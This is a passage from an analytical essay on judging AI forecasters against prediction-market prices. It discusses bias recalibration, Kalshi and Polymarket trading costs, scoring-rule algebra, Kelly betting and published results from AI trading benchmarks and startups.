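A recalibrated price depends on the estimate of the bias, which can change with how a researcher weights the trades. Le's slope of 1.83 for political contracts with two days to a week left comes from weighting each trade by its size. With all trades weighted equally, the slope is 0.54 lower, and a 70-cent price becomes 75% instead of 83%. An AI that answered 79% might beat either benchmark and lose to the other. The best choice is to weight the earlier data the same way as the test questions. If each contract gets one forecast and equal weight in the test, each should also get equal weight when the slope is estimated.

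Even the direction of the bias can depend on how it is measured. With Polymarket contracts counted equally, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that longshots lost 6.3% but paid off 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. Both can be true. If one contract costs 1 cent and is worth half a cent, and another costs 8 cents and is worth 9, their average return is a loss of about 19%, but they are underpriced by an average of a quarter of a cent. A correction meant to improve the Brier score would raise these prices, while a bettor looking at returns would avoid longshots.

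A single category can also include contracts whose prices err in opposite directions. One to three hours before the close, Le's slope for all political contracts is 0.93, so a price of 70 cents implies a 69% chance. For Electoral College contracts alone the slope is 1.81, and the same price implies 82%. An AI that answered 80% on Electoral College contracts priced at 70 cents would easily beat a price recalibrated with the slope for all political contracts, just by recognizing the type of question.

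Splitting the data further makes the estimate of each group's bias noisier. Le divided Kalshi's trades into 216 groups by category, time left and trade size, and estimates that roughly half the variation in slope between groups is noise. Even if no group were biased, about 11 of the 216 would look biased at the 5% threshold. Correcting for these false biases would make a benchmark less accurate and so easier to beat. Le also fitted a model that pulls uncertain estimates toward the average, which reduced the extra slope for politics by about a third. That model seems a better basis for a benchmark than 216 separate corrections.

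A correction for market bias can miss a large error confined to a few contracts. Qiu and Qiu fitted a flexible curve to weather-market prices from December to May and tested it in July, where it did not significantly improve any of their three scores. The overpriced late favorites were too few to affect those overall scores much, but an AI could have exploited the error by betting only against them.

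Biases also change over time. Whelan predicts in *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future* that they will decline, and Kalshi's already seemed to be shrinking in early 2025. Le leaves open whether the patterns are stable. If 10-cent contracts paid off 8% of the time in the past but pay off 9.5% of the time during the test, the recalibrated price of 8% is further from the truth than the raw price, and an AI that copies the raw price will beat it. The AI should therefore have to beat both the raw and the recalibrated price, and the researcher should refit the correction regularly, using only contracts that have settled by each forecast date.

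### Is exploiting a bias good judgment?

A developer could object that the control unfairly denies an AI credit for answering 8%. That answer is more accurate than the market price of 10 cents, which the traders left in place even though they could have read the same research. Judging a case by how similar cases usually turn out is also a large part of what good human forecasters do.

An AI that corrects a market price for a known bias deserves credit for being more accurate than the price, and it may be profitable too. But a spreadsheet with the same public data would do just as well, so the result is poor evidence about the AI's judgment. An AI that can only adjust Kalshi's prices also can't help a company predict whether its own product will ship on time, because there is no price to correct.

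Finding a new bias deserves more credit than applying a published one. Qiu and Qiu discovered the overpriced weather favorites by comparing prices with outcomes. They did not forecast the weather, and they claim no advantage over public forecasts. An AI that made this discovery would have shown insight into traders, even though its answers about temperature would involve no meteorology. To support a claim of such a discovery, the developer should write down the rule, disclose how many other rules the AI tried, and test the rule on later contracts. If the rule reproduces the AI's whole advantage, the AI has found a bias but has shown no further insight into the individual events.

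An AI that understands particular events can tell apart contracts with the same price, category and time left. One test is to shuffle its forecasts among such contracts. Shuffling wouldn't change the score of the rule that always answers 8%. But for the AI that correctly gave 11% to some 10-cent contracts and 5% to others, the Brier score would worsen from 0.0727 to 0.0745, which is worse than the raw price's score. One can also hide the question and give the AI only the price, category and time left. If it does just as well, its advantage didn't come from understanding the event.

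Correcting a known bias isn't always easy to distinguish from judging a particular event. In Chen and colleagues' markets, the overpricing was 6.3 points for goals that take effort, such as exercising or finishing a piece of writing, and about half a point for outcomes the person wouldn't want, such as a relapse. An AI that sorts questions into these two kinds uses some of their content but still applies a general rule. If the categories kept getting narrower, each event would eventually have its own. A workable test is whether someone could have written the rule before seeing the questions. Researchers can also repeat the shuffle within progressively narrower groups and report how much of the AI's advantage depends on differences the groups don't capture.

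## What it costs to turn a better forecast into profit

An AI that understands particular events better than traders do still has to pay to bet on them. Suppose traders offer to buy a contract at 49 cents and to sell it at 51, so the midpoint is 50, and the AI correctly gives the event a 53% chance. Each contract is worth 3 cents more than the market's estimate, but on Kalshi trading costs can use up nearly all of that difference.

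### One trade, cost by cost

Fees come first. Kalshi's 2022 schedule sets the fee for C contracts at price P, in dollars, at

0.07 × C × P × (1 − P),

rounded up to the next cent. River Markets, a vendor of trading services, lists the same rate in 2026. On a large order at 51 cents, this comes to 1.75 cents per contract, which leaves 1.25 cents of the AI's 3.

Although cheap contracts have a lower fee per contract, the fee is a larger share of the stake. At 10 cents the fee is 0.63 cents, or 6.3% of the stake, compared with 3.5% at 50 cents and 0.7% at 90 cents. Flat fees take an even larger share of the stake on longshots. Robinhood charges 2 cents per contract (InGame, 2026), which is 40% of the price of a 5-cent contract.

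Polymarket uses Kalshi's formula with lower rates: 0.05 for elections, sports, finance and technology, 0.01 for economics, weather, culture and most other politics, and zero for geopolitics. The AI's trade would cost 1.25 cents in an election market and 0.25 cents in an economics market. (Under Polymarket US's *Trading Fee Schedule*, customers of the separate American exchange pay a small percentage of the price instead.)

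The spread costs another cent, because the AI has to pay 51 cents rather than the midpoint of 50. On Kalshi, that leaves a quarter of a cent of expected profit.

The AI could instead post its own offer to buy at 49 cents. Traders who post offers pay no fee on Polymarket, and InGame reports that Kalshi charges them a quarter of its usual rate, and only in some markets. If somebody accepts, the AI gets a contract worth 53 cents for at most 49.44 cents. But the offer may go unfilled, and the people most eager to sell may have information the AI lacks. Suppose half the sellers have fresh news that cuts the chance to 45%. The AI's purchases are then worth 49 cents on average, so any fee makes it lose money, even though its forecast was right when it posted the offer.

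Slippage limits how much the AI can buy at a profit. Suppose traders offer 500 contracts at 51 cents, 500 at 52, and the rest at 53 or more. On Kalshi, a contract bought at 52 costs 53.75 cents with the fee but is worth only 53, so the AI should buy only the first 500. The busiest markets have many more contracts on offer near the best price. For a Kalshi order of 50,000 contracts in July 2026, River Markets reports slippage of 0.11 cents, while the fees were $598, or about 1.2 cents per contract.

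Simulated trading records often leave out slippage. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) assumes that an AI's orders don't move Polymarket's prices. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) has a better design: it replays recorded Kalshi order books, charges fees and can make posted offers wait in a queue. But it covers only four events so far. The one language model tested, gpt-4.1-nano, lost 2.8%, but it is too weak for that result to show how current AI would perform.

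The trade also ties up money until the event resolves. At 4% interest, 52.75 cents would earn 0.17 cents in 30 days, so the trade makes only 0.08 cents more than a bank account would. If the event is more than about six weeks away, the AI's owner would earn more by leaving the money in the bank. Some exchanges reduce this cost. ForecastEx, for example, pays interest on the money behind open positions, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Fees*.

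The table follows the trade under three fee schedules, in cents per contract for the first 500 contracts:

| | Kalshi | Polymarket, election | Polymarket, economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge at the midpoint | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| After the fee | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| After the spread | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| After 30 days' interest | 0.08 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| Largest order worth placing | 500 contracts | 500 contracts | 1,000 contracts |
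| Expected profit on that order | $0.39 | $2.89 | $10.80 |

On Kalshi, the owner risks $264 to win $236, for an average gain of 39 cents. Buying more would reduce that gain, because the remaining offers cost more than the contracts are worth.

The owner still has to pay for the AI out of those 39 cents. If each forecast costs 10 cents in computing and search, and one question in ten offers a trade, the AI costs a dollar per trade. That turns the Kalshi trade into a loss and takes about a third of the profit on the election trade. A cost of 10 cents per forecast would also have used up almost all the profit in Gu and colleagues' small live trial, where the agent made $160.67 from 1,605 forecasts before computing costs. Larger bets would make the AI's cost a smaller share of each bet, but only where enough contracts are on offer.

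### Errors that nobody can trade away

In the Kalshi example, buying Yes is profitable only if the true chance is above 52.75%, and buying No only if it is below 47.25%. If the true chance is between those figures, the price can stay wrong even if every trader knows it, because nobody gains by accepting an offer. An AI that always knew the true chance within this band would remain more accurate than the price but never find an offer worth accepting, so its owner's failure to profit would not be evidence against its forecasts.

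Waiting for the payout widens the band. If the contract resolves in a year and money earns 4%, the band runs from about 45% to 55%. An AI whose five-point disagreements with the price were always correct would only about break even, although that edge is large enough to show up in an accuracy test with 2,470 questions.

The band is narrower in percentage points for cheap contracts. With offers to buy at 4 cents and sell at 6, it runs from about 3.7% to 6.4%. Becker found that Kalshi contracts priced at 5 cents won 4.18% of the time, which is inside this band, so a trader who accepted those offers could not have profited from the error. Traders who post offers can profit from errors inside the band because they earn the spread instead of paying it, but only if someone accepts their offers.

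When an exchange changes its fees, it changes how large a pricing error must be before trading on it is profitable. Until November 20, 2026, Polymarket charged a rate of 0.05 on weather markets, and it now charges 0.01. For a 50-cent weather contract with a 2-cent spread, this lowered the threshold from 2.25 points to 1.25. An AI that correctly identified two-point errors would have gone from losing money to making it, with no improvement in its forecasts. Polymarket raised its rate on election markets from 0.04 to 0.05.

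Anyone who pays to find a pricing error can profit only if the error is large enough to cover both the research and the trading costs. Grossman and Stiglitz's model includes the cost of research but not of trading, so real prices can stay further from the truth than research costs alone would allow.

### How accuracy and profit are related

Trading costs are only part of the reason why accuracy and profit come apart. The rest is in how a forecaster sizes its bets, and a line of algebra shows how. Let f be the forecast, q the price and X the outcome (1 or 0). Then

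2(f − q)(X − q) = [(q − X)² − (f − X)²] + (f − q)².

The left side is the profit from buying 2(f − q) Yes contracts at price q, or from buying No if f is below q. The square brackets contain the score gap, the amount by which the forecast's Brier score beats the price's. The last term is the divergence, or how far the forecast is from the price. The two sides are equal whatever the outcome, so their averages are equal too.

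Gu and colleagues proved a general version in July 2026, for any number of outcomes and any strictly proper scoring rule:

expected profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss.

Liquidity loss is their term for slippage. Each scoring rule has a matching way to size bets. For the Brier score, bets are proportional to the difference between the forecast and the price. Since divergence is never negative, a forecaster that is more accurate than the price makes money on average as long as slippage doesn't exceed the divergence.

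The overconfident forecaster described earlier answers 90% when the price is 50 cents and the true chance is 60%. We can use the formula to see how this forecaster can make money. On Gu and colleagues' doubled Brier scale, the price's error relative to the true chance is 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 and the forecast's is 2 × 0.3² = 0.18, so the score gap is −0.16. The divergence is 2 × 0.4² = 0.32, so without slippage the expected profit is 0.32 − 0.16 = 0.16.

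A direct calculation gives the same result. With the doubling, the rule buys 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 Yes contracts, each worth 10 cents more than it costs, for a profit of 16 cents. If the forecaster had correctly answered 60%, it would have bought 0.4 contracts and made 4 cents, the same return per dollar. The exaggeration only made the bet larger, so the return doesn't show that 90% was far too high.

In this formula, fees and the spread are part of the price the forecaster has to beat. Under Gu and colleagues' rule, it places no bet when its forecast lies between the buying and selling prices. In the Kalshi trade, the AI's edge falls from 0.0009 against the midpoint of 50 cents to about 0.000006 against the full cost of 52.75 cents.

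Older prediction markets often used an automated market maker, a program that sells contracts and raises the price with every purchase. In those markets, a forecaster who trades until the price equals the forecast pays slippage equal to the divergence, so the two terms cancel and expected profit equals the score gap. This may be why people assume that a forecaster who beats the price must make money. On Kalshi and Polymarket, slippage depends on the offers other traders have posted, so the terms no longer cancel.

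Even without slippage, a more accurate forecaster can lose money if it sizes its bets badly. Suppose ten contracts each cost 50 cents. On nine of them the AI answers 52% and the true chance is 48%. On the tenth it answers 65%, which is the true chance. The AI's expected Brier score is better than the price's by about 0.0012 per question, because its one large correction outweighs nine small mistakes. But if it buys one contract on each question, it has an expected loss of 2 cents on each of the nine and an expected gain of 15 cents on the tenth, for a total expected loss of 3 cents. If it instead buys 2(f − q) contracts on each question, where f is its forecast and q is the price, it has a total expected gain of 3.8 cents.

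Gu and colleagues also proved that any rule with this guarantee is essentially the same as theirs. The guarantee covers only average profit, so long losing runs are still possible, and the rule isn't designed to maximize profit. The guarantee also assumes that the forecaster is more accurate than the price, which is usually the claim in dispute.

### Why Kelly betting can lose with a better forecast

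Many professional gamblers size their bets by the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956. It gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. When the forecast f is above the price q, the stake is a fraction (f − q)/(1 − q) of the bettor's wealth. With a forecast of 53% and a price of 50 cents, the stake is 6%. At the full Kalshi cost of 52.75 cents, it drops to about 0.5%, so by this rule the 500-contract order would be the right size for a bettor with about $50,000.

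A Kelly bettor bets as if the forecast, f, were the true probability. If the price is q, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by f/q if the event happens and by (1 − f)/(1 − q) if it doesn't, so the logarithm of wealth changes by exactly the forecast's logarithmic score minus the price's. FutureEval uses the same kind of score. A forecaster that beats the price on the Brier score but loses to it on the logarithmic score will therefore lose money by Kelly betting.

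Suppose a Yes contract costs 5 cents, the true chance is 3%, and the AI's forecast is 1.2%. The forecast is slightly closer to the truth than the price is, and No is the right bet. But the Kelly criterion, applied to the AI's forecast, gives a stake of 76% of its wealth. The AI usually wins a little, but it loses the whole stake about once in 33 bets. If it keeps making such bets, its wealth typically halves every 145 bets, even though each bet has a positive expected profit.

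With three or more outcomes, even the expected profit can be negative. In another of Gu and colleagues' examples, the true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%, the prices are 80, 10 and 10 cents, and the forecast is 64%, 32% and 4%. The forecast is more accurate than the prices by the Brier score. A Kelly bettor splits each dollar in proportion to the forecast, putting 64 cents on the first outcome and only 4 cents on the most likely one, and gets back 72 cents on average. A bettor using the rule that matches the Brier score makes money on average from the same forecast, mostly by betting against the overpriced first outcome.

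### What happened when AI forecasts became bets

Prophet Arena, a benchmark built mainly at the University of Chicago, turns AI forecasts into simulated bets on Kalshi. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested 23 versions of language models on 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025. Every model received the same news and the current prices. For each contract, the simulation spent one dollar on Yes or No, whichever was the better buy according to the model's forecast.

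Every model lost money on average. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, returning 98.2 cents per dollar, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, returning 80.5 cents. Gu and colleagues describe several AI agents as more accurate than the market, but Yang and colleagues' results show only one ahead. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a Brier score of 0.184, compared with 0.187 for the market price, and their intervals overlap almost completely. Another GPT-5 setting tied with the price. Since the models saw the prices, a score this close to the market's could be reached without much independent judgment.

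GPT-5 still lost 5.7 cents per dollar, and the interval excludes breaking even. Fees can't explain the loss, because the return calculation doesn't deduct any. The one-dollar rule probably explains much of it. A dollar buys 50 contracts at 2 cents but only two at 50 cents, so the same small forecasting error loses more money on cheap contracts. If a contract costs 2 cents and has a 1% chance of paying out, an AI that forecasts 3% spends its dollar on Yes and gets back 50 cents on average, even though its expected Brier score is only 0.0003 worse than the price's.

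The two measures also differ because the Brier score counts every event equally, while the return counts every contract equally. There were about 53 contracts per event, and when only one of 53 outcomes can happen, most of the contracts have to be cheap. As a result, the rankings barely agree. GPT-4o was 16th by Brier score, in a table that includes the price, and second by return. Its return could also be luck, because the intervals for the five most profitable models all include breaking even.

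Some of the models were more accurate than the market price when the event was still far off, but the price was more accurate in the final hours. If this pattern holds generally, AI forecasts have their largest advantage on the contracts that tie up money the longest.

Gu and colleagues tested betting rules on a newer and larger set of 94,453 forecasts by 18 model versions on Kalshi and Polymarket events. They simulated purchases at the recorded buying and selling prices and assumed no slippage. The table compares returns under four of their rules. "B" marks a version of the prompt, and "one bet per event" means betting only on the contract with the largest disagreement.

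| Model | Accuracy against the price | Bets proportional to disagreement | Equal bets | One bet per event | Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | Better | +38.9% | +8.6% | +8.8% | −100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Better | +29.0% | +2.2% | −19.3% | −100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Better | +26.7% | +4.3% | −13.2% | +1,247% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | Slightly worse | +16.8% | +3.8% | −3.5% | −100% |

Proportional bets did far better than equal ones with the same forecasts. Five of the 18 models were more accurate than the price, and all five made a significant profit with proportional bets. Those profits are not independent evidence of skill, because in a simulation without slippage, a better score than the price's guarantees a profit from proportional bets. GPT-5.5 (B) also made a profit, even though its score was a little worse than the price's, perhaps by luck, because its forecasts diverged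 enough from the price to more than make up the difference. Eight of the 18 models lost money with proportional bets.

The Kelly results are harder to interpret because Gu and colleagues' printed formula contains an error. It divides the gap between forecast and price by 1 − q even when the bet is on No, where the correct divisor is q. With a price of 90 cents and a forecast of 70%, the printed formula gives a stake of twice the bettor's wealth, which requires borrowing, while the correct formula gives 22%. If they ran the formula as printed, some of the ruin in the table came from borrowing that Kelly betting never requires. Overconfident forecasts would also hurt bettors who used the correct formula, but perhaps less often.

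Returns of 27% to 39% would still be profitable after fees, since Kalshi's fee is never much more than 7% of the stake on a large order. Slippage is a bigger worry, because the proportional rule bets the most on the largest disagreements, which may be most common in markets where few contracts are on offer. A 39% return limited to the first $20 of each contract would show a real edge in forecasting but earn little money.

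### What profit adds to an accuracy test

A real profit shows that somebody was willing to trade at the price. An accuracy test can credit an AI with beating a price that was hours old, or one at which nobody could have bought. A completed trade rules that out and gives the forecast a date that the developer can't change later. If there are enough independent bets to rule out luck, profit from accepting other traders' offers also shows that the AI found pricing errors larger than its trading costs.

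Trading costs make it much harder to show that a profit isn't luck. With a 3-cent edge at the midpoint, about 1,720 equal bets give an 80% chance of detecting the edge. On Kalshi, the fee and the spread reduce that edge to a quarter of a cent, but the outcomes of the bets vary just as much, so detecting it would take roughly 245,000 bets. An AI could therefore pass an accuracy test within a year or two but never trade enough to show that it is profitable.

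Profit also can't show whether an AI's probabilities are right. The 90% forecast made money, but a company that relied on it to decide whether to build a factory could make an expensive mistake.

A developer can measure accuracy separately from profit by scoring every forecast, including those that led to no bet, and reporting the return before costs and after each one. For the Kalshi trade, the expected return is 6% at the midpoint, 4% at the offered price and 0.5% after the fee, and it turns negative once the owner pays for the AI. Somebody who saw only the last figure would conclude that the AI's forecast was no better than the market's, when it was three points better.

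## Real-money betting and trading records

A bettor can profit from an aggregate without improving on it. Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017) did this with soccer odds in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*. They made no forecasts of their own. They assumed that the average odds of up to 32 bookmakers were right apart from the bookmakers' margin, and bet whenever one bookmaker offered much better odds than the rest.

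If the average odds on a home win are 2.00, they imply a 50% chance. Over ten years of matches, home wins happened about 3.4 percentage points less often than the average odds implied, because the odds include the bookmakers' margin, so the true chance is about 46.6%. To be safe, the rule subtracts five points from the 50% and converts the remaining 45% back into odds of 2.22. It places a bet if any bookmaker offers more than that. A dollar staked at 2.22 gains about 3.5 cents on average.

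They tested the rule in two simulations, then on paper (checking that the odds were really on offer but staking nothing), and finally with real money:

| Stage | Bets | Return | Random bets at the best odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, final odds, 2005 to 2015 | 56,435 | 3.5% | −3.3% |
| Simulation, odds one to five hours before the match, 2015 to 2016 | 6,994 | 9.9% | 0.2% |
| Paper trading, 2016 | 407 | 5.5% | |
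| Real money, 2016 | 265 | 8.5% | |
| Paper and real money together | 672 | 6.2% | −0.7% |

The last column shows that random bets at the best available odds broke even in the second simulation, so taking the best odds was enough to cancel the bookmakers' margin. An AI that bets at the best of 32 prices has the same advantage, and its return should be compared with that of random bets at those prices.

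The simulations are good evidence that the rule worked. Kaunitz and his coauthors picked the five-point cutoff because it performed well on the ten-year data, but the second simulation used later matches. The real-money record is much weaker evidence. With 265 bets at typical odds of 2.3, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so luck alone could easily produce an 8.5% return. For the paper bets and real bets together, Kaunitz and his coauthors calculated that random betting would do as well about one time in 11.

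A few months after the real betting began, bookmakers started to restrict the accounts, and one capped a bet at $1.25. Smaller stakes may also explain an oddity in the figures, since the reported profit of $957.50 on 265 full bets of $50 would be a return of 7.2%. The experiment ended after five months. Throughout, the average odds remained the best forecast anyone involved had. An AI could make the same profit by following the same rule, without knowing anything about soccer.

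### A $200 account on Kalshi

An exchange earns fees whoever wins, so it has less reason than a bookmaker to turn winners away. Gu and colleagues tested their betting rule on the Kalshi exchange for 26 days in April and May 2026, starting with $200. Every two hours, an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 forecast the open markets, except those with ambiguous rules or question types that language models handle badly. The agent bet in proportion to the gap between its forecast and the price. It also adjusted its positions as prices and forecasts changed, so part of its profit may have come from price movements rather than outcomes.

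The agent filled 236 of its 396 orders, in 129 markets, and ended with $360.67, a return of 80.3% after $26.31 in fees. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return would have been 24.2%, so those six trades produced about 70% of the profit.

Gu and his coauthors also report the agent's Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. It was about 0.18 for daily returns. Multiplying by the square root of 365 gives an annual ratio of 3.35 (90% interval 0.90 to 6.12), which most investors would consider high.

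Annualizing the ratio adds no data, though. The usual approximation puts the standard error of the daily ratio at 1/√26, or 0.20, which is larger than the ratio itself. On that basis, the annual interval runs from about −3 to 10, and an agent with no edge would do this well nearly one month in five. The published interval is narrower, perhaps because the gains came on a few very good days, which the approximation handles badly. Under either interval, 26 days is too short a record to tell whether the agent forecast well or was lucky.

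The trial's profit breakdown attributes 72 of the 80 percentage points to the agent being more accurate than the price, but luck on the same trades would raise both figures.

Gu and colleagues tested whether their rule could make money despite spreads, fees and unfilled orders, and on a very small scale it did. They say they weren't trying to establish reliable profits. Fees reduced the agent's profit by about 14%. One of the five authors works at Kalshi, which earns money when people trade, so it would be good for someone else to repeat the trial with a larger account.

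### Bigger accounts and a whole season

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, from January 12 to March 9, 2026. All six chose from the same 29 series of markets and made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. They could search the web and keep notes, and each could put at most 15% of its account into one market.

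Every account lost money. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, lost the least (16.0%), and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lost the most (30.8%).

The account of a preliminary version of another xAI model, Grok 4.20, was up 15.5% after 26 days, the length of the $200 trial. Five days later, it lost 9% in one session when several related positions settled against it. It finished the test down 20.0%. Its record would have looked better if published in early February than it did in March.

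Trading costs may explain some of the losses, so the losses don't necessarily mean that the models' forecasts were terrible. Each model closed between 51% and 83% of its positions early, and buying and then selling a 50-cent contract can cost about 11% of the stake. At that rate, a model with no edge that turned over its whole account twice would lose about a fifth of it. An account trading at random under the same rules would have shown how much of the loss came from costs.

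The test was also narrow. Weather contracts made up 71% to 97% of the positions held to settlement, depending on the model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test worked largely as a weather-forecasting benchmark.

From February 9, the same models also traded real money on Polymarket, where they could choose any market, and lost 1.1% on average. One never traded and another made just 18 trades, which keeps losses small. *Prediction Arena* contrasts this with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same four weeks, a figure that looks too high because the account values show a loss of about 12% between February 14 and March 9.

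Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, used a simulated soccer season instead of live trading. They gave five models decades of match data and took them through the 2023–24 English Premier League season one matchday at a time. The models had to write their own statistical software, bet against bookmakers' closing odds, and make their money grow as fast as possible in the long run. Each model played the season five times:

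| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Bets per season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 202 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 221 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 360 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 178 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit. The models typically gave the actual result 2% to 8% less probability than the odds did on the bets they placed. The odds also included a margin of 5.3%, so a model as accurate as the odds would still have lost about 5% of its stakes.

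Some of the differences between models have little to do with judging soccer. Kimi wrote a correct function for Kelly betting, never used it, and ended one run by accidentally staking 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. One GPT-5.4 run worked out that it couldn't beat the odds and cut its bets to pennies for the rest of the season. This sensible decision improved its return but didn't require a better forecast of any match.

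Since the season ended before the models' training cutoffs, their training data could have included the results. GPT-5.4 wrote that it remembered Manchester City beating Burnley 3–0, then followed its statistical model as instructed. Leaked answers should have helped the models, so their losses are fairly convincing evidence that they had no edge over Premier League closing odds, which are among the hardest prices to beat. Newer models may do better.

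A person with two years' experience of building soccer models earned 5.1% on 39 bets after a week of preparation. But by that person's own probabilities, the bets had a 38% chance of losing money overall. Neither one good season from one person nor one good run from GPT-5.4 shows that the task is beatable.

### What the startups have published

Startups report much better results than these tests show. FutureSearch has published more detail than most. *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* describes a simulated $100,000 account that the company set up on February 26, 2026. Its AI forecast 153 Kalshi markets, and the simulation took positions in 24, buying only what the real order books offered at acceptable prices.

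Because of that last condition, the simulation could invest only about half the money. The AI disagreed most with the market about whether SpaceX would launch more than 12 times that month. It gave a 45% chance when the price was 6 cents, but only $60 worth of contracts was available.

Four of the 24 positions in FutureSearch's portfolio concerned the Texas Senate race, and all four favored Jasmine Crockett over James Talarico for the Democratic nomination. These positions took up almost a third of the invested money, so one primary could have decided whether the AI looked good, even though FutureSearch presents the portfolio as diverse. The write-up lists the starting positions but no returns.

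The forecasts also aren't independent of other people's. FutureSearch runs six research agents on each question, and one of them looks up other forecasters' predictions and prediction market prices. The company leaves out sports, cryptocurrency and questions where insiders may know the answer, because it expects other traders to have the advantage there. That is a sound way to look for profit, but a good result would apply only to the kinds of markets it includes.

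FutureSearch's stock-market record is more impressive. In August 2025, it forecast every company in the S&P 500 and built a paper portfolio that bet on the most undervalued shares and against the most overvalued. By May 2026, the portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 3.1 and an annualized alpha of 21%. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from nine months of data has a standard error of roughly 1.2, so luck is an unlikely explanation if FutureSearch tried only this portfolio. The result would be harder to achieve with real money, because real trades move prices. Beating share prices is also a different task from forecasting events.

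The most striking claim comes from another startup, Preseen. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander reports that a founder told him his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Agarwal (2026), in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, identifies the founder as Theo Summer, puts the total at roughly $1.9 million, and dates it to before the company existed. Agarwal led the investment in Preseen, so he has an interest in the story. He praises the company for having other people keep its scores, which is true of its Metaculus results, including first place in a finance tournament against humans, but not of the Kalshi profit, for which he gives no trading records.

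Luck is a poor explanation when one person makes a single $35 deposit and reaches $1.9 million. If every bet is fair, the bettor's expected wealth stays at $35. The chance of reaching $1.9 million is then at most 35 divided by 1.9 million, or about 1 in 54,000, because any higher chance would push the expected wealth above $35. Fees lower the chance further.

Luck is a better explanation if many people tried. Out of 100,000 people who each gambled $35 as aggressively as possible, one or two might win that much, and those are the people investors and bloggers would meet. Earlier deposits matter for the same reason. Someone who lost $35 a hundred times before the winning streak had up to a hundred times the chance of someone who deposited only once.

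A skilled bettor could also achieve this growth. With a correct ten-point edge on 50-cent contracts, a Kelly bettor's wealth grows by about 2% per bet, so turning $35 into $1.9 million would take about 540 bets in sequence. After Kalshi's fee and a 2-cent spread, it would take about 1,000, or five a day for seven months.

The last few doublings would be the hardest, because a Kelly bettor with $1 million and that edge would want to stake about $200,000 on one contract, far more than most Kalshi markets could absorb. This fits the founder's statement to Alexander that the AI could not repeat the feat because it had already taken the easy money and other people with similar AIs were now competing for the rest.

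If the numbers are right, some kind of edge seems to me more likely than pure luck, though it may not have been an edge in judgment.

### What an outsider would need

Agarwal's figure gives a starting balance, a final balance and a length of time. To learn from it whether an AI forecasts better than the market, an outsider would need much more:

- **Every account, with its deposits and withdrawals.** This includes accounts that the founder abandoned, and accounts in the names of partners or relatives. Otherwise the record may cover only the winner of several attempts.
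- **Every order, including those that nobody filled.** An AI might seem to make excellent trades because the exchange filled its orders only when prices happened to be moving its way, or it might have missed its best opportunities.
- **Timestamps for the forecasts as well as the trades.** The forecast has to exist before the trade. A log should also show when a person overruled the AI, since the profit might belong to the person.
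- **The source of each profit.** Speed, arbitrage and supplying liquidity can all make money without a better forecast.

Kalshi could confirm the trades and balances, but only the founder could supply the forecasts.

The last item, that the profit came from forecasting, is the hardest to establish, because traders can also profit from arbitrage, supplying liquidity, or speed. In arbitrage, a trader might buy Yes for 45 cents on one exchange and No on the same event for 52 cents on another. The pair costs 97 cents and pays a dollar whatever happens. A trader who supplies liquidity earns the spread between the buying and selling prices. Trading on speed is closer to forecasting. If a weather station publishes a temperature that means a contract will pay a dollar, and the contract stays at 60 cents for another ten seconds, a program can buy it before people react. The program is using information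 that the price doesn't reflect yet, but anyone who read the same temperature a moment later would have that information too.

One way to separate these sources is to recalculate the profit as if the AI had traded later at the midpoint. Suppose an account bought 10,000 contracts at an average of 48 cents and they paid out 55 cents on average, for a profit of $700. If the midpoint an hour after each purchase averaged 53 cents, then $500 of the profit came from buying early or at a good price. Someone who made the same purchases an hour later at the midpoint would have made only $200.

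The split is imperfect because a slow market might take an hour to reflect real insight, and the AI's own purchases might have raised the price. Using several delays, such as a minute, an hour and a day, would make the split clearer. Pairs of trades that cancel each other's risk should come out of the calculation first, because their profit doesn't depend on the outcome.

### When AI traders help set the price

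If the founder is right that similar AIs now compete for the same trades, today's price partly reflects AI judgment, so an AI that beats it is not beating a purely human aggregate.

Suppose human traders give an event a 50% chance, AI traders give it 60%, and 60% is right. If the price is the average belief weighted by money, it is 50 cents when only humans trade and 53 cents when AI traders have 30% of the money. A new AI that also answers 60% would beat the human price by 0.01 on average on the Brier score, but it would beat the mixed price by only 0.0049. Demonstrating its advantage would then take about 1,260 questions instead of 620. As AI traders' share of the money grows, the measured edge of an equally good AI falls toward zero.

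A year-by-year comparison of AI forecasts with market prices could show no progress even if both were improving. It could also hide mistakes that the AI being tested shares with AIs already trading in the market.

Bad AI traders cause the opposite problem, because they make the price easier to beat. Suppose that humans correctly give an event a 60% chance, while AI traders with 30% of the money give it 40%. The price is then 54 cents. A new AI that answers 57% is more accurate than the price and could make money trading against it, but it is less accurate than the human traders. Accounts like those in *Prediction Arena* are too small to distort a busy market this way, though a few inaccurate bots could more easily distort a thin one. Traders who keep losing also eventually run out of money.

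Trading records alone can't separate human judgment from machine judgment in a price. An account number doesn't show whether a person or a program chose the trade, and a person may have asked a chatbot before buying. An AI that beats a 2026 price has beaten the mixture of people and machines trading that day, which may have done better or worse than the people would have alone.
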